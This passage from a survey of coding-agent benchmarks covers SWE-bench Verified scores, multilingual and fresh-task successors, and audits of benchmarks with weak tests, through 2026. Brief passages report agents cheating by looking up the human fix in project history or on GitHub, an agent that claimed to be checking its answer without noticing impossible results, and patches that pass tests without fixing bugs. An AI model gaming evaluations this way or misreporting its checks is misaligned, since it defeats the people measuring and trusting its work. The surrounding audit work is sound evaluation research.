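The estimates assume an engineer who already knows the project, and they may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the issues rated under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues are too few to correct all the estimates, and Brand and Denain note that METR did not specify how well these engineers knew the code. The estimates still rise with the size of the fix.

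The tasks also cover a narrow range. In an analysis cited by Brand and Denain, Amazon classed 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and more than 80% come from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

Much of this follows from how the two teams chose tasks. Requiring a merged pull request with new tests favours small, isolated bugs. The human review then removed vague issues, including some that a programmer could have resolved by learning more about the project or asking a colleague. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects by itself. It would be weaker evidence that a model can design new software or work in a company's private code,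 which models are unlikely to have seen in training.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The best score on Verified rose from 33.2% to 80.9% in 15 months. Brand and Denain report 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, and 70.2% for the same model with a custom harness. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5% SWE-bench score* (2025) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 with a score of 74.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9% the same week. The 0.4-point difference means little, because OpenAI left out 23 tasks that it could not run reliably, while Anthropic used all 500. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score would have been 71.5%.

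In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, TechInformed reported. Scores then seemed to stop rising. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, and two weeks later Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, according to the tracking site There's An AI For That. On 23 February OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

Other developers kept reporting them, and in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had not been sure that such a score was possible. By June Anthropic had reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). DataNorth's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* gives 96.0% for Opus 5, which was released on 24 July. OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of about 84%, so scores this far above it can't be read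 as a direct measure of repair skill.

Developers choose their own harnesses, which makes their figures hard to compare over time. Vals AI ran 88 combinations of model and harness, nearly all with mini-SWE-agent. It also reports each model's results on the 42 tasks rated as taking one to four hours.

| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI, all 500 tasks | Vals AI, under 15 minutes | Vals AI, 1 to 4 hours |
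|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 74.9% (477 tasks) | 69.0% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 80.9% | 76.4% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 80.8% | 78.2% | 90% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 87.6% | 82.0% | 90% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (by June 2026) | 88.6% | 88.6% | 93% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 96.0% | 97.0% | 98% | 90% |

Better harnesses cannot explain most of this rise, since scores also climbed when the harness stayed the same. The largest gains were on the longer tasks. GPT-5 could already do most of the quick repairs, but it resolved only about a quarter of the tasks rated at one to four hours. The gap between developers' scores and Vals AI's also closed, which suggests that the newest models depend less on special tools. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the plain harness, mini-SWE-agent, and 76.4% in OpenAI's own coding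 tool, Codex. However, the Codex runs averaged less than two minutes per task, compared with seven in mini-SWE-agent, so the model may have done less work in Codex.

In Vals AI's final ranking, dated 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 came first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The difference between first and third is four tasks. GLM 5.3 Flash resolved 92.0% of the tasks at a cost of about two cents per task, whereas in 2024 SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo spent an average of $1.59 on each task it solved. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

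## Testing languages other than Python

SWE-bench Verified, HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 and BigCodeBench contain only Python problems. Programmers write code for web pages mostly in JavaScript, and operating systems and databases mostly in C and C++. A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show how well a model would do at that work.

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, attribute the focus on Python to machine learning researchers' familiarity with the language and to its being the best-represented one in models' training data. The original Codex was fine-tuned on 159 GB of Python code alone.

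Python is also easy to test. A grader can put a model's function and a few checks into one file and run it without a separate build step. Whole projects need more preparation in any language, but SWE-bench supplied later researchers with containers and installation scripts for Python. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes configuring containers by hand for projects in four languages. Each language has its own installation tools, such as Maven for Java and npm for JavaScript.

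Many evaluations still cover only one language. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 earlier benchmarks, eight of which cover a single language. It also lists 17 research systems that generate code for larger projects. Researchers had tested 15 of these on Python, seven of them on Python alone. Rashid and colleagues warn that agents tuned to one narrow benchmark develop skills that do not carry over to other work.

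### What a Python score leaves out

One HumanEval problem is to find the largest negative number and the smallest positive number in a list, returning None for either if it does not exist. Cassano and colleagues reproduce a Codex answer that replaces an empty list of negative numbers with None and then tries to take the maximum of None. Python accepts this program, which crashes only when a test supplies a list with no negative numbers.

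In Rust, a list and a possibly missing value have different types. The Rust compiler, which checks a program and turns it into machine code, would reject code that used one in place of the other before any test ran. Languages with this kind of checking, including Java, Go and C++, are called statically typed. A model's code has to be more consistent to pass these checks, but the error messages help an agent find its mistakes.

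Python tests also leave out manual memory management, because Python frees memory automatically. In C, the programmer decides when to release each block of memory, and a wrong decision can crash the program or create a security hole. User interfaces are left out too, since a test of what a function returns can't check whether a button appears in the right place on a web page.

### Translating HumanEval and MBPP

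The easiest way to test other languages was to convert the existing Python problems. MultiPL-E does this for 18 languages, with one translation program per language, typically about 200 lines long. These programs can be short because they convert only the function's first line, its description, the tests and, where the language needs them, the types. They don't have to translate a solution, since the model being tested writes it.

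Here is how the rules turn the problem about negative and positive numbers into Rust, with the function's name shortened:

| Part | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| First line | `def lsi(lst: List[int]) -> Tuple[Optional[int], Optional[int]]` | `fn lsi(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>)` |
| Word in the description | list | vector |
| Test input | `[2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` | `vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` |
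| Expected result | `(None, 1)` | `(None, Some(1))` |

The 1 becomes `Some(1)` because Rust marks a value that could have been missing. MultiPL-E also takes MBPP's tests out of the prompts and uses them as hidden tests.

Cassano and colleagues tested a newer version of Codex, which solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python with one attempt each. Its JavaScript score was 2.3 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript were about the same as in Python. On MBPP, however, it did best in Python.

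The researchers sorted the languages into four groups by GitHub activity and a popularity index to see whether common languages had an advantage. Codex did reliably better in the most common group than in the other three. One exception was Lua, which accounts for only 0.2% of GitHub activity but was Codex's ninth-best language. Files in Racket, a much rarer language, begin with `#lang racket`, which resembles a heading in the text format Markdown, and Codex often went on to write Markdown instead of a program.

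Static types made no overall difference to Codex's scores. Running its TypeScript programs without checking types first did not significantly change the pass rate, so the type checker had mostly been rejecting programs that would have failed anyway.

The translation affected the results. Perl functions have no named arguments, so MultiPL-E adds a line that names the arguments. Without that line, Codex's Perl score fell by 8 points. So a low score in one language can partly reflect how the researchers wrote the prompt.

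The translated problems are also still designed around Python. Bash, a language for running commands, has no natural equivalent of a Python list, so MultiPL-E writes lists as text with spaces between the items. It leaves out C because C lacks natural counterparts for Python's data types, so it doesn't cover the best-known language with manual memory management. Cassano and colleagues' main caveat is a broader version of this problem, that programmers use C++ and JavaScript for very different jobs but MultiPL-E tests both with the same short exercises.

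Contamination of the original benchmark also affects its translations. Cassano and colleagues argued that any leak of HumanEval's Python solutions had little effect, because Codex did equally well in languages for which no such solutions existed. But a model that has memorized a Python solution may be able to rewrite it in JavaScript, which would raise its scores in both languages. The translated tests are also no more thorough than the originals, which means many of the wrong programs that pass in Python would pass in other languages.

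### Collecting repairs from other projects

The other remedy was to repeat the SWE-bench method on projects in other languages. Four benchmarks did this in 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | Builder | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal (October 2024) | SWE-bench team | 619 | Mainly JavaScript and TypeScript |
| Multi-SWE-bench (April 2025) | ByteDance | 1,632 | Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C, C++ |
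| SWE-PolyBench (April 2025) | Amazon Web Services | 2,110 | JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Java |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (2025) | Kabir Khandpur with the SWE-bench team | 300 | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust |

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) covers user-facing JavaScript software, and its issues include images. Its containers needed the Chrome browser so that tests could display web pages. Because its tasks differ from SWE-bench's in both language and the use of images, a lower score on them can't be attributed to the language alone.

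ByteDance had 68 expert annotators check 2,456 candidate tasks for Multi-SWE-bench, and kept 1,632. ByteDance Seed's *Multi-SWE-bench* announcement reported that some models with high Python scores struggled in other languages. A later conference paper, *Multi-SWE-bench*, counts 2,132 tasks because it includes 500 in Python, the same number as in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-PolyBench is the largest of the four, but 83% of its tasks are in JavaScript or TypeScript, so its overall score mostly measures performance in those two languages. Rashid and colleagues also made a balanced set with 125 tasks per language. They found that performance varied across languages. The agents did best in Python, according to Fast Feed's *Amazon’s SWE-PolyBench just exposed the dirty secret about your AI coding assistant*, a summary of press coverage of the launch.

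SWE-bench Multilingual gives the clearest figure for the gap. Kabir Khandpur ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent and a limit of $2.50. It resolved 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. The results varied widely by language:

| Language | Resolved | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 58% | 43 |
| Java | 53% | 43 |
| PHP | 49% | 43 |
| Ruby | 43% | 44 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 35% | 43 |
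| Go | 31% | 42 |
| C and C++ | 29% | 42 |

A language's popularity does not explain this order, since Rust came first and JavaScript came near the bottom. Each language has so few tasks that chance could move its figure by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

### Harder tasks, faulty tests or weaker skill

Khandpur concluded that language models are more proficient in Python. That may be right, but a 20-point gap between two sets of tasks could have other causes.

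Tasks in other languages may be harder. In SWE-PolyBench, the human solution changes an average of 3.6 files for a Java task and 2.0 for a Python task. In SWE-bench Verified, the average is 1.2. An agent equally good at Java and Python could still do worse on the Java tasks. Khandpur's tasks have no human ratings of difficulty, and the size of the fix was a poor substitute, since the Rust fixes were longer than average.

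A single project can also distort a language's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved only 2 of the 14 tasks from Caddy, a web server written in Go. Excluding those tasks would have raised the model's Go score from 31% to 39%. The problem persists in newer benchmarks such as *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), which tests how well models reorganize existing code in seven languages. In that benchmark, 25 of the 28 TypeScript tasks come from Angular, a framework for building web applications.

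Faulty environments and tests lower scores too. *SWE-bench Multimodal* reports that the software could be installed and the tests run for only 679 of 1,478 candidate tasks, and Khandpur discarded about 30% of candidate projects because they would not build or took too long. Running the human solution reveals an environment that never works, but it does not reveal a test that depends on a name found only in that solution, since the solution passes. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) notes that such tests can fail correct repairs. In September 2025, five months after release, the Multi-SWE-bench team gave every task hints describing the variables newly defined in the fix and its tests. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from guessing names wrong.

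The harness can also favour Python. Khandpur notes that many open-source agents have Python support written into them. Agentless, for example, starts by using a code parser to find the relevant functions and classes. SWE-agent, which Khandpur tested, does not work this way, so built-in Python support explains less of Khandpur's result. Khandpur also found that SWE-agent took similar actions in successful and failed attempts, and inferred that the model was the main limit. But all these attempts were on the multilingual tasks, so comparing them can't show whether SWE-agent worked differently in Python.

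### PolyCodeEval and the gap in 2026

PolyCodeEval, which a team at Tianjin University published in October 2026, found no general advantage for Python. It has 2,590 tasks from 58 open-source projects in Python, Java, Go, C++ and JavaScript. The model has to write a missing function, a whole file or an entire project, rather than repair a bug. The grader then builds the project and runs its tests.

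The table gives the share of tasks in which the code built and passed every test. RepoCoder is a research system that searches the project for related code, writes a draft, and uses the draft to search again. Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4.

| Language | Functions, GPT-5.4 alone | Functions, GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder | Files, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 42.5% | 42.1% | 61.5% |
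| Java | 33.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Go | 46.6% | 72.2% | 82.9% |
| C++ | 52.4% | 78.5% | 66.0% |
| JavaScript | 55.0% | 77.3% | 88.5% |

Yang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and method on the functions. Python had the lowest score in nine of them and the highest in none. The file results are weaker evidence because only 13 of the 150 file tasks are in Python. For whole projects, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got one of 13 Python projects fully right when starting from a written specification, but no language had more than 13 projects.

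The languages differ in when mistakes come to light. When GPT-5.4 worked alone, 56% of its C++ functions built, and about 94% of those passed every test. In Python, 71% built, but only about 60% of those passed. The C++ compiler had probably removed many bad programs before testing began, and the C++ tests may also have been less demanding. Python's lower pass rate therefore does not establish that models are now worse at Python, even though its functions were not unusually long.

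The projects' original tests varied in quality. Those in the Java projects ran only 31% of the lines of code on average. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more tests until more than 85% of the lines in every project were covered. This made the benchmark fairer, but a test can run a line without detecting that its result is wrong. The projects are also public, so some models may have been trained on more of the solutions in one language than in another.

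PolyCodeEval can't show whether the gap that Khandpur measured has closed, because it tests writing missing code rather than fixing reported bugs. A direct check would run the same new model and harness on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Developers still use SWE-bench Multilingual, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes running the benchmark with mini-SWE-agent. But the best Verified scores are already around 97%, so Python scores can barely rise. Further progress on the multilingual tasks will therefore narrow the gap in scores, even if models remain better at Python in ways that Verified is too easy to detect.

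Newer benchmarks of work on whole projects often include several languages from the start. *RealSWE* (2026) notes that SWE-bench Pro includes languages other than Python. According to *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, 34 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks are in Python, and TypeScript and Go each have about as many. Only five are in Rust, so one task moves the Rust score by 20 percentage points. SWE-EVO, another recent benchmark, is entirely in Python.

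## Harder, fresher and private repository tests since 2025

The tasks in SWE-bench are old, public and mostly small. Since 2025, researchers and companies have built successors that still grade agents with automatic tests. Some add new issues regularly, and some use code that AI developers are unlikely to have trained on. Others test agents on paid work, general computer work or much longer projects. Each change makes the scores harder to check or compare, or more expensive to produce.

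### New issues every month

An agent can't have memorized the fix for a bug that nobody had reported when its training ended. LiveCodeBench already used this idea for contest problems. Repository tasks are harder to produce because each one needs a working installation of an old version of a project. The SWE-bench team had set these up by hand. In May 2025, two teams published ways to automate this setup with language models.

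Nebius, a cloud computing company, built *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) from about 450,000 pull requests in more than 30,000 Python projects, which it filtered to 153,400 candidates. A language model read each project's setup files, wrote installation instructions, and revised them when something failed. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The team then ran the tests with and without the human fix and kept 21,336 tasks, which it published mainly for training agents. It chose 294 of them, from 169 projects, for the benchmark.

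People could not review that many tasks, so the team trained a model to predict the labels that human reviewers had given when they made SWE-bench Verified. The model's labels are a weak substitute for human review. In a trial on 413 examples, it was right 79% of the time about whether an issue was clear, while giving every issue the same label would have been right 80% of the time. It was right 67% of the time about whether tests were unfair, compared with 56% for giving every example the same label.

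Nebius itself runs every model five times with the same simple harness, and flags any score that includes tasks older than the model. GPT-4.1 had the best early result, resolving 31.1% of tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% of those from March and April. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 21.3% of the March and April tasks, compared with 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the Verified scores, but they acknowledge that some of their own tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would produce the same gap.

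Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live showed a similar drop. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues from January 2024 or later. An agent set up each project by trying commands until the project's own tests passed. To keep old code working, the researchers made the installer ignore any library version released after the code. The best combination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands harness, resolved 19.25% of the tasks, compared with 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings.

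Zhang and colleagues suspected that agents had become too closely fitted to SWE-bench. The best agent resolved 23.0% of the tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.9% of the others, even though the other projects were smaller. The first group has only 216 tasks, so chance could explain the difference. Larger repairs probably also lowered the scores, since the human fixes average 103 changed lines, compared with about 14 in SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, and none whose fix touched seven or more files. It did about equally well on issues from early 2024 and early 2025, although memorization should have helped more with the older ones.

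Replacing a benchmark's tasks makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. In SWE-rebench's January 2026 round, which had 48 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 scored 42.1%, according to AI-Radar. On the February leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026), which was based on 57 new tasks, the same two models scored 65.3% and 62.8%. Nebius had also removed a limit of 80 steps, dropped worked examples from the prompt, and begun telling agents the names of functions that some hidden tests call. The published scores don't show how much each of these changes affected the results.

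Scores from the same month are easier to compare, but the rankings are unstable because there are so few tasks. The top ten entries in February were within 5.3 percentage points of each other, or about three tasks. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, fell from first place in January to seventeenth in February.

Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects by June 2025, according to the benchmark's website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). Microsoft keeps two subsets, lite and verified, frozen so that leaderboard comparisons remain fair, according to the benchmark's documentation. Models with later training cutoffs can still memorize the tasks in those subsets.

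### Restrictive licences and private code

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, released in September 2025, uses copyleft licenses and unpublished tasks, rather than recent task dates, to reduce the risk that models have trained on its problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's 1,865 tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results are public |
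| Held-out | 858 | 12 similar projects | Private, for later checks on overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Code is private, results are public |

The public and held-out projects have copyleft licences, such as the GPL. Anyone can use the code, but a company that distributes software built on it generally has to release that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that AI companies would therefore leave such code out of their training data. The deterrent is only legal, since anyone can still download the code.

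The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are larger than those in Verified, where 161 of the 500 need changes to only one or two lines. Every solution in Pro changes at least 10 lines, and the average is 107 lines across 4.1 files. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so a model can't do well just by knowing Django. People rewrote each task description, added a list of requirements, and named any functions or classes that the tests use. This makes unfair failures less likely. It also gives the agent a detailed specification to implement, so it has less need to work out what a vague report means.

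In Deng and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on the public set, at 43.6%, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest on the commercial set, at 17.8%. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial set. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Models might also have seen some of the public code in training, or the commercial set might contain more faulty tasks. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they can't inspect the commercial tasks. OpenAI's 2026 audit of the benchmark covered only the public set.

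OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. CodingFleet (2026), which tracks coding benchmarks, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Deng and colleagues' paper reports 43.6%, well above OpenAI's starting figure, so the size of the rise depends on which early run is the baseline.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro depend on the harness, as they do on SWE-bench. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, reran the public set for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command-line harness and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the smallest version of the model, GPT-5.4 nano, Codex raised the score from 37.4% to 52.1%. CAIS also found agents looking up the human fix in the project's history or on GitHub. It hid the history and blocked the site, but warned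 that stronger models might find other ways to cheat.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026).

Real-SWE uses only private code, licensed from companies that run it in their products. In one task from Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a billing service is sending invoices without tax. The agent has to apply each business's tax arrangement, look up rates from an outside service, exempt certain customers, and keep issuing invoices when the outside service rejects an address. The instructions describe what the business needs, and the agent has to find the relevant code itself.

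Specific Labs ran each model in its developer's own harness where one existed. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, GPT-6 Astra second with 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol last of eight models with 16.2%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and each model tried each task eight times, so Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is four successes out of 80. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each task, but they can't show whether the ten tasks represent company programming. Readers also have to trust that Specific Labs' tests are fair.

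### Freelance jobs and terminal work

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in February 2025, contains more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork that paid a total of $1 million. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some tasks the model writes code, and OpenAI checks the result with tests that operate the finished application as a user would. In others the model acts as a manager and picks the best of several proposals, and the grader compares its choice with the real manager's. Scores can be expressed as money earned, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch, earned about $400,000. Prices measure difficulty without relying on reviewers' guesses, although a client may also pay more for urgent or unpleasant jobs. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) groups SWE-Lancer with SWE-bench Pro as tests of longer and more complex work.

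Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of jobs. Most coding agents work through a terminal, a text window where people control a computer by typing commands. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first version. Volunteers write the tasks by hand, each with a container, a human solution and tests. The tests check what the agent leaves in the container, such as a working server or a file of results, so the task doesn't have to involve repairing code.

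The Terminal-Bench launch post describes a task in which the agent fits curves to two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of how a material scatters light. The file gives wavelengths instead of the usual units. Terminus, the Terminal-Bench team's own agent, looked for the peaks where they would be in the usual units and got impossible results, such as negative heights. It claimed to be checking its answer but did not notice the problem.

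The Terminal-Bench team has replaced or repaired the tasks several times as scores rose.

| Version | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2025) | 80 | 52% in June 2025 |
| 2.0 (November 2025) | 89 | Under 65% in the paper that introduced it |
| 2.1 | 89 | 87.4% in September 2026 |
| 3.0 | 74 | 34.4% at release |

Warp, which makes a terminal program, scored the 52% just over a month after launch, according to Terminal-Bench's *News* (2025). Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that some of the 28 depended on outside software that had since changed, some gave agents too little time or computing power, and some had tests that did not match the instructions. After the repairs, at least one agent had solved every task.

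Terminal-Bench 3.0 was a new and much harder set of tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0. The new tasks also separated models better, with Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 growing from 4.9 points to 12.7. They involve chip designs, mathematical proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores, among other things. Agents may use the internet. The Terminal-Bench team simply tells them not to look for solutions, and found this surprisingly effective.

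Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, leaving 66. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, models refused to do two, two had solutions online, and two had unresolved technical problems. The team also fixed 19 tasks and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, because some earlier failures had come from agents running out of time.

The version numbers now show whether old results are still usable. If the first number changes, evaluators have to run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, scores stay the same. By November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis was using version 4.1, according to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. Under these rules, the step from 4.0 to 4.1 changed only the grading.

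### Longer tasks

DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in five languages. Its builders wrote new tasks and tests for real projects, so no human solution existed for a model to memorize. One task is to extend a small programming language called ABS so users can take every second or third item from a list. The instructions are brief, but *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. In early results, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 58% and Gemini 3 Flash 5%.

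By September 2026 the leading models were close together on DeepSWE. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on version 1.1, according to Keenable's *Fable 5.1 leads the only clean cross-model index*. MindStudio, which sells AI tools, describes the model as roughly level with Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

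Other benchmarks require a whole program. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, the agent starts with an empty folder and a long document describing a Python library, and has to write the complete library. The grader then runs the original project's tests on it. Across 104 libraries, the best agents passed about 40% of the tests on average and rarely got a whole library right. Common failures included stopping too early and writing files that did not work together.

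ProgramBench gives the agent much less explanation. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released it in May 2026 with 200 programs, ranging from small utilities to FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the database SQLite. The agent gets the user documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent has six hours, up to 1,000 steps and no internet access. The documentation doesn't cover everything, so agents have to run the original program to see what it does. Four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions doing this.

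In the first results, no agent reproduced any program well enough to pass every test. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for six programs (3%). A language model wrote the tests, and Vetto found duplicates among them, as well as faulty environments and ways to cheat. It built a set of 50 tasks with more checks. The original programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training, although recalling it from the program's behaviour alone could be difficult. Epoch AI has also built MirrorCode, a benchmark of long coding tasks.

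BOBA-Bench tests agents on a long series of small changes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turns the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent receives one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, and works on the code left by the earlier requests. Hidden tests check the project after every request, but the agent never sees the results. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests.

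Ten models completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. The first figure counts single requests and the second counts whole chains, so some of the drop is simple arithmetic. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of failing each request, it would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. In the experiment, 39% of chains had no failed request or broken test along the way. The other completed chains had at least one of these problems but passed all the tests by the end.

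The stronger evidence comes from comparing the same request on different code. Agents scored at most four points lower on agent-written code that had passed the tests than on the human developers' code. They failed about twice as often on code that contained an undetected mistake, and they were poor at finding such mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished work was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Telling the agent only that its work had failed, and allowing one repair after each failure, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

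Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest, at 39.2%. Ten models attempted every chain eight times, for a total of 448,000 requests. The margin of error for each model is still five or six points, because the requests in a chain depend on one another. Some other benchmarks of this kind are much smaller. Cuadron and Gupta list one with only seven projects and a margin of about 30 points.

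### How long each benchmark stayed informative

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (August 2024) | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 23.3% (autumn 2025) | 80.3% (June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Under 65% (version 2.0) | 87.4% (September 2026) |
| DeepSWE | 70% (GPT-5.5) | 74.1% (September 2026) |
| SWE-rebench | 31.1% (tasks from January 2025) | 65.3% (tasks from February 2026) |

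SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and its best score started lower, but that score passed 80% in eight months, while Verified's took 15. Models were improving faster by the time Pro came out, and changes of harness probably added to the rise. Copyleft licences could not have prevented this because they protect against memorization, not improvements in agents.

DeepSWE left less room for improvement from the start, because a model could already solve 70% of its tasks. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, but had dropped it from its coding index by November 2026.

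SWE-rebench and Terminal-Bench have lasted longer because their builders keep changing the tasks. SWE-rebench can still rank models within a single month, but the rise in its scores from 31.1% to 65.3% reflects different tasks and looser rules as well as better models. A Terminal-Bench score means little without the version number. Fable 5, for example, scored 83.8% on one version and 33.8% on another.

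ProgramBench left the most room for improvement at release. Its graders also record the share of tests each rebuilt program passes, so the scores can show progress well before any agent fully reproduces a program.

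## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

Hidden tests can pass a patch that leaves the bug in place or fail one that fixes it. A correct patch can also pass unfairly, because the model remembered the human fix or the agent looked it up. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have reviewed tasks, patches and records of agents' work to find out how often these problems occur. They mostly find reasons to lower scores when they reread passing patches, and to raise scores when they study failed tasks.

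### Early checks on passing patches

In SWE-Bench+ (2024), an early audit, Aleithan and colleagues read the patches that had passed when SWE-agent ran with GPT-4. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) reports that they found some issue reports or comments that disclosed the solution and some tests that were inadequate. A disclosed solution leaves the agent little to work out, but a weak test is more serious because a patch can pass it without fixing the bug.

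Checking patches by hand is slow, so *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automated much of the work. The tool uses GPT-4o to find where a project needs more tests and to write them. It then runs the new tests on two copies of the project, one with the gold patch and one with the agent's patch. If the copies behave differently, two of the researchers examine the case to decide whether the original tests had missed something.

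One example is a task from Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two lists of data, x and y. The original test had missing values in both lists. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removed the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one with a missing value only in x.

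Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with too few tests. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them were wrong. The grading software also had a fault in how it read test names from a log. When an entry ran over two lines, it could record a comment, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong passes. Together, the two repairs removed 169 wrong passes, allowing for overlap.

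That is an average of fewer than four patches, or less than one percentage point, for each of the 45 agents on the leaderboard. The leader's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with an agent that had started at 54.2%, and 11 of the 45 agents changed rank. The method probably missed some incorrect patches, since it could catch one only if GPT-4o wrote a test that the patch failed.

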